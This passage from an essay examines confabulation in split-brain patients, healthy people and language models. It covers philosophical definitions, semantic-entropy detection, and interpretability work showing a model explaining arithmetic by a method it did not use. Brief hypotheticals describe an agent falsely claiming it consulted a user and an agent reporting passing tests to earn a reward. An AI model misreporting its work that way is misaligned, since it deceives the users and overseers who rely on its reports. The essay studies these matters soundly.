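The patient could have said that he didn't know why his left hand had chosen the shovel. Instead, he said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. This explanation connected the claw, the chicken and the shovel, and it contradicted nothing he could put into words. A check for contradictions would have found none unless it also had access to the snow scene, which only his right hemisphere had seen.

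### Claiming the act and the trait

In another experiment, a split-brain patient's right hemisphere received the command to stand up. The patient stood, and the experimenter asked why. In both Marinsek papers, the patient said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. LeDoux and colleagues report that P.S. answered, "Oh, I needed to stretch". These may be two separate trials, or the story may have changed in the retelling. Either answer would be a confabulation, because the speaking hemisphere had never received the command.

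Marinsek and Gazzaniga call this an illusion of control. The patient accepts the movement as his own and supplies an intention behind it. In a similar case, the word "smile" went to the right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient drew a smiling face. When the experimenter asked why, he replied, "Who wants a sad face around?"

Patient L.B. went further and drew a conclusion about his own character. Sperry and two colleagues showed pictures to his right hemisphere, and he gave each one a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After three thumbs-down in a row, the experimenter questioned the last one, and L.B. remarked, "Guess I'm antisocial." Marinsek and Gazzaniga point out that he could have said that he hadn't given the thumbs-down, or that his right brain was being antisocial. Instead he took the responses as evidence about himself, which they regard as an illusion of unity.

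L.B.'s remark is weaker evidence than the answer about the drink. He may have been joking, and "guess" suggests that he wasn't very committed to it. The responses may also have expressed attitudes he already held, because his right hemisphere's ratings agreed with what he said about the pictures when he could speak about them. For example, he put his thumb down for Hitler and a war scene. Still, the remark shows how easily a person can add a trait to his self-narrative because of a few hand movements.

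A patient can lose one of the two illusions and keep the other. In 1940, two doctors published the case of a woman who found herself opening a door with her right hand while trying to push it shut with her left, and putting on a dress with one hand while pulling it off with the other. She knew she lacked control of her left side, but she blamed poor muscle coordination, and it didn't occur to her that there might be a second agent.

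Gazzaniga attributes all this to the interpreter, a process in the left hemisphere that produces causal explanations whether or not it has the relevant information. In the 1970s he and LeDoux also drew on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it stressful when what happens doesn't match what they expect, and try to reduce the mismatch. A speaker who stood up without having decided to would experience such a mismatch, and a reason for standing would remove it. The dissonance explanation requires the patient to notice, at least briefly, that something is wrong. But LeDoux and colleagues also say that patients "took things in stride", which fits at least as well with a process that explains every action, including the many it explains correctly.

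### Remembering things that fit the story

A single remark can't show whether a bias is general, because nobody knows what the patient would have said on another day. Memory tests avoid this problem by giving each hemisphere many items with known correct answers.

Elizabeth Phelps and Gazzaniga published such a study in 1992. Split-brain patients saw a series of pictures of a familiar activity, such as making cookies. Later they saw the same pictures mixed with new ones, only some of which fitted the activity. Both hemispheres were good at recognizing the old pictures and rejecting the new ones that didn't fit. But when a new picture did fit, the left hemisphere often accepted it as familiar, while the right hemisphere mostly rejected it.

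In *Right-Hemisphere Memory Superiority* (1995), Janet Metcalfe, Margaret Funnell and Gazzaniga reported a similar difference with less story-like material. They ran six experiments on one patient, using faces, abstract shapes and lists of words from a single category. The right hemisphere was again better at rejecting new items that resembled the originals. The left hemisphere's errors with abstract shapes can't come from completing a story, because there is no story to complete. These errors suggest that the left hemisphere generally stores the gist of things, which would also make it easier to accept events that fit a story.

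Korsakoff patients make a similar error when they recall a habit as something that happened this morning. In both cases, the brain mistakes something typical for something that actually occurred. But split-brain patients wrongly accept a picture they might well have seen a few minutes earlier, whereas a Korsakoff patient may be wrong by decades.

These two studies measure the left hemisphere's tendency, but only in recognition. Neither shows a patient giving a reason for an action, so their connection to the chicken shed explanation is an inference.

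### Guessing where the next light will appear

In *The left hemisphere's role in hypothesis formation* (2000), George Wolford, Michael Miller and Gazzaniga used a task in which the patient guesses which of two events will happen next. One event happens more often than the other. For example, if a light appears at the top of a screen on 75% of trials and at the bottom on 25%, in random order, someone who always guesses "top" will be right 75% of the time.

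People usually don't do this. They guess "top" about 75% of the time and "bottom" about 25%, which psychologists call frequency matching. Because the order is random, their guesses have no connection with what comes next, so the probabilities multiply:

- They guess "top" and the light appears at the top on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of trials.
- They guess "bottom" and the light appears at the bottom on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of trials.

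Overall, they are right 62.5% of the time, and over 100 trials they get 12 or 13 fewer correct answers than someone who always guesses the more likely event. In general, if the more likely event has probability *p*, someone who matches is right with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is between one half and 1.

Matching makes more sense for someone who suspects a pattern. Finding the rule behind the sequence could let them be right every time, while always guessing "top" would make them right only 75% of the time. Looking for a rule is a pure loss only when there isn't one. Wolford and his colleagues found that the left hemisphere of split-brain patients matched frequencies, while the right hemisphere came close to always choosing the likelier event. They concluded that the left hemisphere looks for patterns even in random sequences.

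But in a later experiment, reported in *Probability matching in the right hemisphere* (2005), Miller and a colleague used faces, which the right hemisphere processes well, and this time the right hemisphere matched frequencies. So whichever hemisphere handles the material better may be the one that searches for patterns. The left hemisphere would still be the one that explains actions in words, but this might be because it handles language, not because it alone looks for explanations.

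### One hemisphere explains and the other objects

Drawing on these findings and research on other patients, Marinsek and colleagues, who include Gazzaniga, propose that the left hemisphere tends to reduce uncertainty by forming hypotheses and filling gaps. The right hemisphere tends to detect inconsistency, and it rejects hypotheses that conflict with the evidence. In a healthy brain the two work together. When surgery separates them, the speaking left hemisphere continues to produce explanations but loses much of the process that would reject the bad ones.

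Vadim Deglin and Marcel Kinsbourne gave simple logical problems to patients receiving electroconvulsive therapy, which can temporarily suppress one side of the brain. They tested the same patients with each hemisphere suppressed in turn. In one problem, the researchers told patients that every state has a flag and that Zambia is a state, and asked whether Zambia has a flag. With the right hemisphere suppressed, a patient answered, "Each state has a flag, Zambia has also." With the left suppressed, the same patient asked, "how can I know whether it has a flag or not?"

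Research on people with brain damage who deny that a limb is paralysed suggests the same thing. In one study, only those with damage to the right hemisphere still overestimated their ability to do a task just after failing at it.

But the evidence is mixed. Marinsek and colleagues say the strongest evidence against their view comes from two studies that used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the frontal lobe while people solved logical problems. Disrupting the right side made people rely more on their prior beliefs, and disrupting the left removed the influence of those beliefs. These results are roughly the opposite of what Deglin and Kinsbourne had found.

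Split-brain patients don't generally develop delusions, as they might if only the right hemisphere could evaluate ideas. Marinsek and colleagues suggest that these patients have no strange experience to explain, and that the left hemisphere probably retains some ability to evaluate ideas. The first suggestion is a little surprising, since a patient whose own hand undoes her dress has had a strange experience. The second fits better with the fact that patients who give false reasons in the laboratory manage perfectly well at home.

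In *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex*, Goel (2015) accepts the interpreter but proposes a different role for the right hemisphere. He suggests that the interpreter may be a by-product of language, whose structure favours definite statements and simple inferences. He thinks the right prefrontal cortex keeps a question open when the information doesn't settle it. For example, if A is larger than both B and C, a good reasoner draws no conclusion from this about which of B and C is larger.

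The chicken shed answer favours Goel's addition. The answer contradicted nothing that P.S. could put into words, so a detector of inconsistency would have had little to detect. He needed to recognise that his reason was plausible but that he didn't yet know whether it was the real one.

### Few patients and an open dispute

Much of this research depends on the same few patients. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller discuss three of them, J.W., V.P. and D.R., in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Laterality*. Each has a unique medical history. Surgeons cut every connection between the cortical hemispheres in some patients and only the corpus callosum in others. Years of epilepsy may also have changed how these brains were organised before surgery.

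Results can vary even within one patient. When P.S. rated twelve words from good to bad, his hemispheres differed by at least four points on a seven-point scale for half of them, and his right hemisphere rated "mother" and his own name as bad. In a second test, he rated how much he liked each of 16 words, and the hemispheres agreed exactly on 12. Both liked "mom" and "Paul" very much. His right hemisphere may have handled the first scale differently, so the first test alone is not enough to show two people with opposed feelings.

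It is hard to tell how confident patients were in their famous explanations. LeDoux and colleagues say that the left hemisphere "routinely" made sense of responses it had not started, but they don't say how often patients admitted ignorance. A direct question such as "Why did you do that?" also invites an answer, and some patients may have offered their best guess without much conviction. *Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient, DDC, whose confidence was measured. He was very poor at comparing two images on opposite sides of the visual field but felt very confident about his performance.

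The larger dispute is whether split-brain patients have two minds at all. De Haan and colleagues describe findings that don't fit the classic picture. These patients can report that something has appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field, whether they respond in words or with either hand. A patient who said he saw "nothing" on the left may therefore have meant that he couldn't identify or name what was there.

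Yair Pinto, de Haan and their colleagues tested a patient who matched pictures better on the left of his visual field and matched pictures to words better on the right. His results were the same whether he answered with his left hand, right hand or voice. If each hemisphere had its own mind and its own means of response, the way he answered should have mattered a great deal. He may instead be a single person who receives two streams of information that don't combine, like someone watching a film whose sound is out of sync.

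Other researchers can explain such results without giving up the idea of two minds. Connections below the cortex survive the operation, each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, and one hemisphere may pick up cues from small movements that the other initiates. De Haan and colleagues, who disagree with one another, conclude that the evidence can't yet settle the matter.

The dispute affects the illusion of unity more than the interpreter. If a split-brain patient has one mind, then L.B. was right to treat the thumbs-down as his own, and there was no illusion. P.S.'s explanation of the shovel would be ungrounded whether he was one subject or two, because the snow scene guided his hand and had no part in what he said about it. The surviving connections raise a different doubt, because they may have given his left hemisphere some influence over his left arm. But it would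 be a remarkable coincidence if that influence had led him to the one card that matched the snow.

### Reasons from people with intact brains

If explanations like these came only from people with a severed corpus callosum, they would tell us little about ordinary self-narratives. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that healthy people also have little access to the causes of their choices. In one study, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical:

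| Position on the table | Share choosing it | Approximate number of shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 12% | 6 |
| Second from left | 17% | 9 |
| Second from right | 31% | 16 |
| Far right | 40% | 21 |

If position had no effect, each pair should have attracted about 13 people. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with shared theories about what usually causes such behaviour. In several of their studies, observers who only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants, which suggests that the participants had no special source of information.

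Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller challenged this argument in 1978. They argued that an effect may show up when groups are compared even if no single participant can detect it, because each participant sees only one arrangement. In the stocking study, for example, about 13 of the 21 people who chose the pair on the far right might have chosen it anyway, and nobody can tell which 13.

Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) raised a different problem. Shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. Position would then have affected the choice by affecting how shoppers judged quality, so a shopper who mentioned quality would have correctly reported the immediate cause. The judgment would be mistaken, since the stockings were identical, but it could still be the shopper's real reason for choosing that pair.

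Choice-blindness experiments avoid this objection by asking people to explain choices they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had picked it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

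Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Many of those who missed a switch explained why they preferred the face in their hand. Some cited details that only that face had, such as earrings, which can't have been their reason for choosing the other face.

A similar experiment with jam and tea in a supermarket had comparable results. Shoppers missed at least half of the switches, even between very different flavours. In a 2012 study of moral opinions, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed statements on a questionnaire that people had just filled in. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one of two altered statements, and many argued for the opposite of their original answer.

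Some participants may have noticed a switch and been too polite to mention it. Others may have had only a weak preference and lost track of which face they had chosen. If so, they were first mistaken about their choice, and then sensibly described what they liked about the face in front of them. Unlike this second group, P.S. was right about which card his left hand had chosen.

Johansson and his colleagues also found that explanations of switched choices were hard to distinguish from explanations of real ones in their emotion, detail and certainty. Explanations with different causes can sound alike, as P.S.'s reasons for the chicken and the shovel did, so this similarity doesn't establish that people also invent the reasons for their real choices. The experiments show that healthy people can confidently give a reason without access to the real one, but not how often this happens outside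 the laboratory.

### Missing causes and missing memories

Split-brain patients can usually remember their lives, including events long before the operation. P.S. could say who he was and what job he wanted, and he was right that he had just pointed to a shovel. The only thing he didn't know was what had caused the movement. CA, by contrast, had misplaced an entire episode of her life when she said that a sore throat had kept her from school. Reality filtering would not have helped P.S., because his mistake didn't involve an old memory.

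The information missing from the split-brain patient's explanation still exists in his right hemisphere, which saw the snow scene and can direct his left hand to something that matches it. If the experimenter explains what happened, the patient can presumably remember the correction the next day, which many Korsakoff patients could not. But the correction wouldn't tell him why his left hand makes its next choice. He would have to learn to say that his left hand had moved and that he didn't know why.

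## What makes a sincere report a confabulation

Researchers call P.S.'s explanation of the shovel a confabulation, the same word neurologists use for the false memories of Korsakoff patients. Hirstein's *Introduction* (2009) to a collection on confabulation traces the term to German neurologists of the early 1900s, who applied it only to false memory reports by patients with amnesia. Later researchers extended it to people who deny that they are blind or paralysed, to split-brain patients and to healthy people. Some would still restrict it to memory. Those who use it more widely need to say what all these reports have in common.

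### Hirstein's six conditions

William Hirstein first proposed his definition in the book *Brain Fiction* (2005). A person confabulates if and only if all of the following hold:

1. She claims something.
2. She believes it.
3. Her thought is ill-grounded.
4. She doesn't know that it is ill-grounded.
5. She should know that it is.
6. She is confident of what she claims.

Hirstein gives the example of a former office worker who says he spent yesterday at the office doing the year-end inventory, although he retired 20 years ago. His answer is a memory report and P.S.'s is an explanation, so a general definition of confabulation should cover both.

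Both men make their claims in words. Hirstein also counts pointing and drawing as claims, because researchers have described patients as confabulating when they added features to a drawing they were reproducing from memory. P.S.'s pointing to the shovel was therefore a claim of a kind too, but it wasn't a confabulation, because the snow scene gave him good grounds for it.

The belief condition excludes liars, and Hirstein reports a consensus that these patients aren't lying, even though they usually have an obvious motive to appear healthy. The best evidence of belief is what a patient does next. The retired psychiatrist who walked out of therapy to see her patients clearly believed she had some, and the office worker would give similar evidence if he went looking for his briefcase. P.S.'s explanation about the chicken shed gave him nothing to act on, so the evidence that he believed it is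 weaker.

Hirstein thinks that one fault leaves the patient with poor grounds for a claim and a separate fault keeps the patient from noticing. The first is in a system that supplies knowledge. The office worker can no longer remember yesterday, and surgery cut the route that would have carried information about the snow to P.S.'s speech. A person with only this fault would admit the problem, as many patients with hippocampal damage do. So the second fault must be in the brain's executive processes, which check what memory and perception deliver.

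This second fault is plausible in the office worker, but in P.S. it is harder to find. Hirstein suggests that cutting the dense connections between the left and right orbitofrontal regions may have the same effect as damaging the regions themselves. If so, split-brain patients should presumably confabulate about much more than their left hands, but they mostly don't. It seems simpler to suppose that P.S. could still check his explanation but had nothing to check it against.

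Sven Bernecker argues in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* that the ignorance condition is too weak. Suppose the office worker has a hunch, for no good reason, that his memory of the inventory is wrong. He doesn't know that the memory is ill-grounded, so he still meets the condition even though he suspects a problem. Bernecker would instead require that he not believe it is ill-grounded.

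Clinicians are most struck by confabulating patients' confidence. Hirstein notes that many of these patients have weak bodily responses, such as changes in skin conductance, and he suggests that people may not attend to a doubt unless they also feel uncertain. Confidence is harder to use as a criterion for P.S. and L.B., because it is unclear how confident they were. A hesitant report can also come from the same process as a confident one. Hesitation matters mainly to the listener, who is more likely to check a report given with it.

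### Are confabulators at fault?

The most disputed condition is that the person should know better. Hirstein means that properly functioning executive processes would have stopped the claim. The condition fits the office worker, since a healthy retired man would know that he no longer goes to the office. P.S. would have known about the snow if his corpus callosum had been intact.

Healthy people, such as Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers, are harder cases. Bernecker argues that the shoppers couldn't have discovered the influence of position by introspection, and that nobody is obliged to know what they have no means of knowing. In *'Faultless' ignorance* (2009), Bortolotti and Cox also appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can" when they discuss Hirstein's definition.

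An experiment they report illustrates the same point. A hypnotist suggested to participants that one of their arms belonged to somebody else, and told them to forget the suggestion. Participants then had to pick up objects next to that arm. Some used the other arm and, when asked to explain why, gave reasons such as the nearer arm being paralysed. Some said that a doctor who found the arm normal would be wrong. Their reasons were ungrounded, but the hypnotist had made them forget the information they needed to realise this.

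The objection works if "should" expresses a duty. Hirstein seems to mean something closer to the sense in which a heart should pump blood, which implies no blame. But the shoppers' brains were presumably working as healthy brains do and still didn't catch the error, so on this reading too they weren't confabulating. Hirstein can't easily accept that, because he thinks healthy people do confabulate. Bernecker considers requiring only what people should know under normal conditions, but implicit biases, like the one that led the panel member to prefer Tim to Arya, operate under normal conditions.

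It seems better to drop the condition than to repair it, because researchers can find out whether a report has grounds, and whether the speaker noticed any lack of them, without deciding what the speaker ought to have known.

Bortolotti and Cox also complain that definitions like Hirstein's emphasise only the harm that confabulation does to a person's knowledge. They suggest that confabulation may also give people some control over their cognitive life, and so help them build or preserve a sense of self. The office worker's answer, for example, lets him keep thinking of himself as someone with a job to do.

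It is less clear that this benefits his knowledge. In an online discussion titled *Confabulatory explanations*, Bortolotti was tempted to say that a false self is preferable to a fading one, but she could imagine arguments that the advantage lies in functioning or wellbeing. She added that if the sense of self hardly corresponds to reality, leaving some questions about oneself unanswered may not be the worst option. This seems right, since the office worker's answer may preserve a true belief about what he used to do but could also lead him to leave the house for work at eight in the morning.

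### Invented but true

A sincere report can be false without being a confabulation. Defining confabulation as a false claim made without intent to deceive would be much simpler than Hirstein's definition, but he points out that it would need exceptions for jokes, irony and storytelling, and would still include every honest mistake. Suppose a witness sees a blue car under a yellow street lamp and sincerely reports a green one. She is wrong, but the car caused her report, and a white car would have led to a different one.

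Conversely, a confabulation that happens to be true, like Henry's imagined "thirty years", can't be detected from a single answer. Hirstein's example is a Korsakoff patient who correctly says it is Tuesday after getting the day wrong the last four times. Someone who named days at random would be right one time in seven, so a single correct answer is little evidence that the patient knows what day it is.

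The office worker's case shows more precisely what is missing. Suppose his daughter drove him to his old office yesterday to collect some papers, and the visit left no trace in his memory. Today a doctor asks what he did yesterday, and he answers, "I was at the office."

- His answer is true, because he did go there.
- His old routine produced the answer, and yesterday's visit had no part in it.
- If his daughter had driven him to the dentist instead, he would have given the same answer.

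Bernecker's definition of confabulation uses this last test. In genuine remembering, what a person seems to remember depends on what he experienced, so a different experience would have led to a different apparent memory. If he is confabulating, his apparent memory matches his experience only by luck. The daughter would probably take her father's answer as a sign that his memory had improved, but she could find out otherwise by asking him again after a trip to the dentist.

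A grounded report must depend on the event as well as being caused by it. Bernecker describes Jane, who is so depressed that her memory turns every friendly meeting into an unfriendly one. One day she meets Jennifer, who openly dislikes her, and later she recalls that Jennifer was unfriendly. Her apparent memory is true, and the meeting helped cause it, but she would have recalled an unfriendly Jennifer however Jennifer had behaved.

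Bernecker also prefers this test to Hirstein's because "ill-grounded" can mean "unjustified". In his example, Jill knows that President Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, but her friends trick her with convincing evidence that it happened in 1964. He holds that she still remembers the right year but is no longer justified in believing it. Some philosophers also think that a belief is justified if it fits well with the person's other beliefs, and by that standard MG's story about having brought a friend to the hospital may have been justified. A causal test gives the right result in both cases, because Jill's memory came from what she had learned and MG's story did not come from any real friend.

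### Distorted memories and invented ones

The philosopher Sarah Robins separates confabulation from misremembering by asking whether an apparent memory is accurate and whether it uses information retained from the event, as Michaelian (2018) explains in *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining*. Robins's standard example of misremembering is an experiment in which people study a list of words such as "hospital", "sick" and "nurse", and later recall "doctor", which wasn't on it. They are wrong, but they could make this mistake only because they had retained the theme of the list. A confabulation, on Robins's account, is false and doesn't use such retained information.

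Kourken Michaelian disagrees with Robins about what separates the two errors. He holds a simulation theory of memory, on which the same system in the brain imagines past, future and merely possible events. To remember is to imagine the past reliably, whether or not the brain has kept any information from the event. By "reliable" he means only that the system tends to produce accurate results, as a good coffee machine tends to produce drinkable coffee. In confabulation, the system is unreliable. These are Robins's classification and Michaelian's first version of his own:

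| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Robins: information retained | Remembering | Misremembering |
| Robins: no information retained | Relearning | Confabulation |
| Michaelian: reliable process | Remembering | Misremembering |
| Michaelian: unreliable process | True confabulation | False confabulation |

Robins's scheme would have to classify the office worker's true answer as relearning, although he had not relearned anything. Bernecker avoids this problem by keeping Robins's emphasis on causes but no longer requiring confabulations to be false.

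Habits confabulations pose a harder problem for any account based on retained information. CA may really have missed school with a sore throat, some sixty years before her doctor asked how her disease had begun. If a report counted as misremembering whenever it drew on a real event, CA would be misremembering, and so would many typical Korsakoff patients. The retained information has to come from the event the report is about. CA's answer was about the start of her current disease, but it didn't come from anything she retained from that event.

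Bernecker's main argument against the simulation theory is that it doesn't explain why memories match past events so often if no causal process connects the two. Michaelian replies that retained information usually does contribute, and that general knowledge and memories of other events also help keep what we imagine accurate. He thinks that in some cases general knowledge and memories of other events are enough on their own.

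Bernecker has a good example in boundary extension, where people remember seeing more of a scene than a picture showed. This happens often, and what people add is usually right. Bernecker treats it as confabulation produced by a reliable process, which would refute the simulation theory. Michaelian answers that healthy people do this all the time, so the term "confabulation" would stop being useful if it covered such cases.

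Michaelian seems right about boundary extension, but reliability is a poor guide to whether a particular event took place. Suppose a coding agent nearly always consults the user before releasing a repair, and writes in its summary that it did so this time, when it did not. The process that produced that line is quite reliable, because such lines are usually true, so Michaelian's scheme would apparently class the line as misremembering. But the user wants to know whether the agent asked her this time, and its good record on other days doesn't settle that. The causal test is better for reports about particular promises, approvals and decisions.

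In his 2018 paper, Michaelian also gives monitoring a role. He says typical confabulators have an unreliable memory and fail to recognise that something has gone wrong. These are close to Hirstein's two faults, although Michaelian thinks someone with an unreliable memory and good monitoring would still sometimes confabulate.

In a case from the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, a man tells a friend about an accident, then loses all memory of it in a second accident. The friend tells him about the first accident, but he later forgets that conversation and believes he remembers the accident itself. He is wrong about his source, but his belief still depends on the accident, because the friend would have told him something different if something different had happened. An agent that reads an accurate summary of its earlier work is in a similar position. It retains nothing from that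 work, but its report can still be grounded in it.

### Can a language model be sincere?

Belief is the condition that is difficult to apply to a language model. A model can easily make a claim that lacks grounds. Confidence is also simple to apply if it is a feature of the text. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as confident if it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. Even the disputed condition that the speaker should know better applies naturally to a model writing a handoff summary, because the model normally has the transcript in its input.

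One argument that language models lack beliefs is that they may give incompatible answers when asked the same question several times. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes this to indicate that no stable belief lies behind the answers. The philosopher John Searle holds that a mental state can be about something only if it is at least potentially conscious. If he is right and language models have no conscious states, they have no beliefs and can't confabulate in Hirstein's sense. Finally, a model trained to continue text will assert one thing in the role of a doctor and the opposite in the role of a patient. Sincerity means saying what one thinks, and it isn't obvious that the model thinks anything apart from the role.

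The strongest argument for attributing beliefs to AI agents is that people already attribute beliefs on the evidence of behaviour. When a Korsakoff patient repeats his story, draws conclusions from it and acts on it, doctors conclude that he believes it. Some AI agents treat their own stories in the same way. If a belief is just whatever state plays this part in speech, reasoning and action, it would be arbitrary to deny that a system with such a state has beliefs.

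Inconsistent answers don't rule out belief either. When someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues use this example to introduce a type of model error that disappears when the researcher rephrases the question. But if a model's answer about a particular fact changes from sample to sample, there is little reason to credit it with a belief about that fact.

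There may also be a way to compare a model's output with something internal. *Confabulation*, a paper on language models that shares its title with the essay about Tim and Arya, mentions research that describes confabulation as a mismatch between a model's confidence in its output and an internal representation of truthfulness, which researchers measure with a probe. If such measurements are sound, there is something internal that the output can match or fail to match, which sincerity seems to require. The measurements might also count against sincerity, since a model that asserts a claim it internally represents as false would be more like a liar than like Henry.

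Researchers sometimes attribute belief with much less support. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) suggests that a model may "honestly believe" a prompt that refers to a nonexistent section, because its answers go along with the instruction. Those answers show that the model followed the instruction, but an actor who knew the section was missing could do the same.

None of these arguments settles the question, and Searle's will persuade only people who already accept his view of consciousness. For most purposes a functional reading is enough, on which a system confabulates when it asserts something without grounds, then relies on it, and gives no sign that the grounds are missing. The agent in the payment example meets all three conditions when it releases the repair.

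Hirstein defines confabulation partly in terms of belief, and reliance on a claim can largely take belief's place. Suppose an agent reports that all its tests passed because it gets a reward for saying so, but keeps repairing the code that failed. It is still acting on the failure, so the report is closer to a lie. An agent that writes a character's false memory into a novel doesn't rely on that memory either. If an agent stops repairing the code, plans the release and repeats the claim even where nobody would reward it, the report looks much more like a confabulation.

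An ungrounded line in a model's summary becomes a confabulation in the full functional sense only when the agent or its successor continues from it. That may never happen with a single chat answer, so it is often impossible to tell whether a false answer was a confabulation or a deception.

### What AI researchers mean by the word

AI researchers more often speak of "hallucination", which in people means experiencing something that isn't there. *Confabulation*, the paper on language models, gives one reason to prefer "confabulation", which is that it doesn't imply that a model has sensory experiences. The term still makes a comparison with a human disorder. NIST, the United States standards institute, uses "confabulation" in its 2024 guidance on generative AI and notes that some commenters objected to both "hallucination" and "fabrication" for attributing human characteristics to machines.

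NIST's definition is broad enough to include a mistake in arithmetic. It covers any erroneous or false content that a system presents confidently, including output that departs from the system's input or contradicts its earlier statements.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) uses a much narrower definition. An answer is a confabulation only if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D. The definition excludes errors that a model consistently repeats from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model "lies" for a reward.

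To detect confabulations, they sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all groups. If five of the ten answers name G12C and five name G12D, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero, even if they are wrong.

Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, the method scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. A simpler measure that didn't group answers by meaning scored 0.69. The models included Llama 2 and others of its generation, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models confabulate.

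Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite kind of error, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They test each question with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and different sampling settings. If any attempt gives the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If every attempt is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation, probably because the model lacks the knowledge or cannot retrieve it. They admit that the boundary depends on the number of attempts, since one more paraphrase might have succeeded.

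*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) adds a definition based on wording. It represents texts as points in a mathematical space, where texts with similar vocabulary and structure lie close together. A confabulation falls outside the region of plausible answers, as an invented institution or mechanism might. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia isn't a confabulation by this definition, because "Sydney" is the kind of answer the question calls for.

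The definitions disagree even about simple errors:

| | G12D in some samples and G12C in others | Sydney in every sample and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Confabulation | Not a confabulation |
| Kim and colleagues | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Marín | Probably not a confabulation | Not a confabulation |

Some uses have even less to do with the clinical one. To build test data, Marín had a non-expert write answers from memory to questions beyond their knowledge, and he calls the result provoked confabulation. Unlike a confabulating patient, though, the writer presumably knew that the answers were guesses. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) have models propose events that are missing from historical archives, within the limits of the surviving evidence. This is deliberate conjecture, and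 it misleads nobody as long as historians present it as such.

An audit by Kim and colleagues suggests that "hallucination" is no better defined. Only 35% of the 91 research papers they examined defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a survey of 24 first authors, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

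Here, "confabulation" has its clinical and philosophical sense, interpreted functionally for AI systems. A confabulation doesn't have to be false or vary between samples. If a model wrote "I confirmed the fix with the user" every time it summarised the same transcript, the line's semantic entropy would be zero, but the claim would still have no grounds. "Hallucination" remains the general term for false or unsupported output, including output that the system marks as uncertain or never relies on.

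## How language models explain and recount themselves

When someone asks a language model how it reached an answer, it usually gives a clear explanation. Its training text contains many examples of people explaining themselves, so it can write an explanation whether or not the explanation is accurate. Experimenters knew that P.S. was wrong about the shovel because they had chosen the pictures. Researchers can also record a language model's internal computation, or change part of that computation and see whether the explanation changes.

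### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how some features activate others. For 36 + 59 they found two routes running in parallel:

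- One route estimates the total. It adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets something near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. The model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The model then combines the two results, and the number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method people learn at school. The researchers also traced the computation behind "95" in this longer conversation and found the same features, so the model hadn't switched to the school method.

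Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to do sums through a separate process, in which training shaped whatever internal steps gave the right answer. Nisbett and Wilson accounted for their stocking shoppers' explanations in a similar way.

The reply may not be confabulation, because "How did you get that?" can be a request for a way to work out the sum, and carrying the 1 is a good way. The tracing method could also have missed a weaker process that does carry the 1, since it works on a simplified substitute for the model and gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

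The last-digit feature was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation from the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature does affect the model's output. A model can apparently explain a correct answer with a method it didn't use, but we can't tell from one sum how often this happens.

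### Putting a word in the model's mouth

In the addition study, researchers compared an explanation with a computation that they left alone. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that change the computation. He tested Anthropic's Claude models, from Claude 3 to Claude Opus 4.1. One experiment works as follows:

1. The researcher shows the model a sentence about a painting that hangs crookedly on a wall, and asks what word comes to mind.
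2. Before the model can answer, the researcher writes "bread" in the place where its answer would go. This is called a prefill.
3. The researcher asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model typically apologises and calls it an accident.
4. The researcher runs the same conversation again, but adds a pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. He adds it only at points before the prefilled word.
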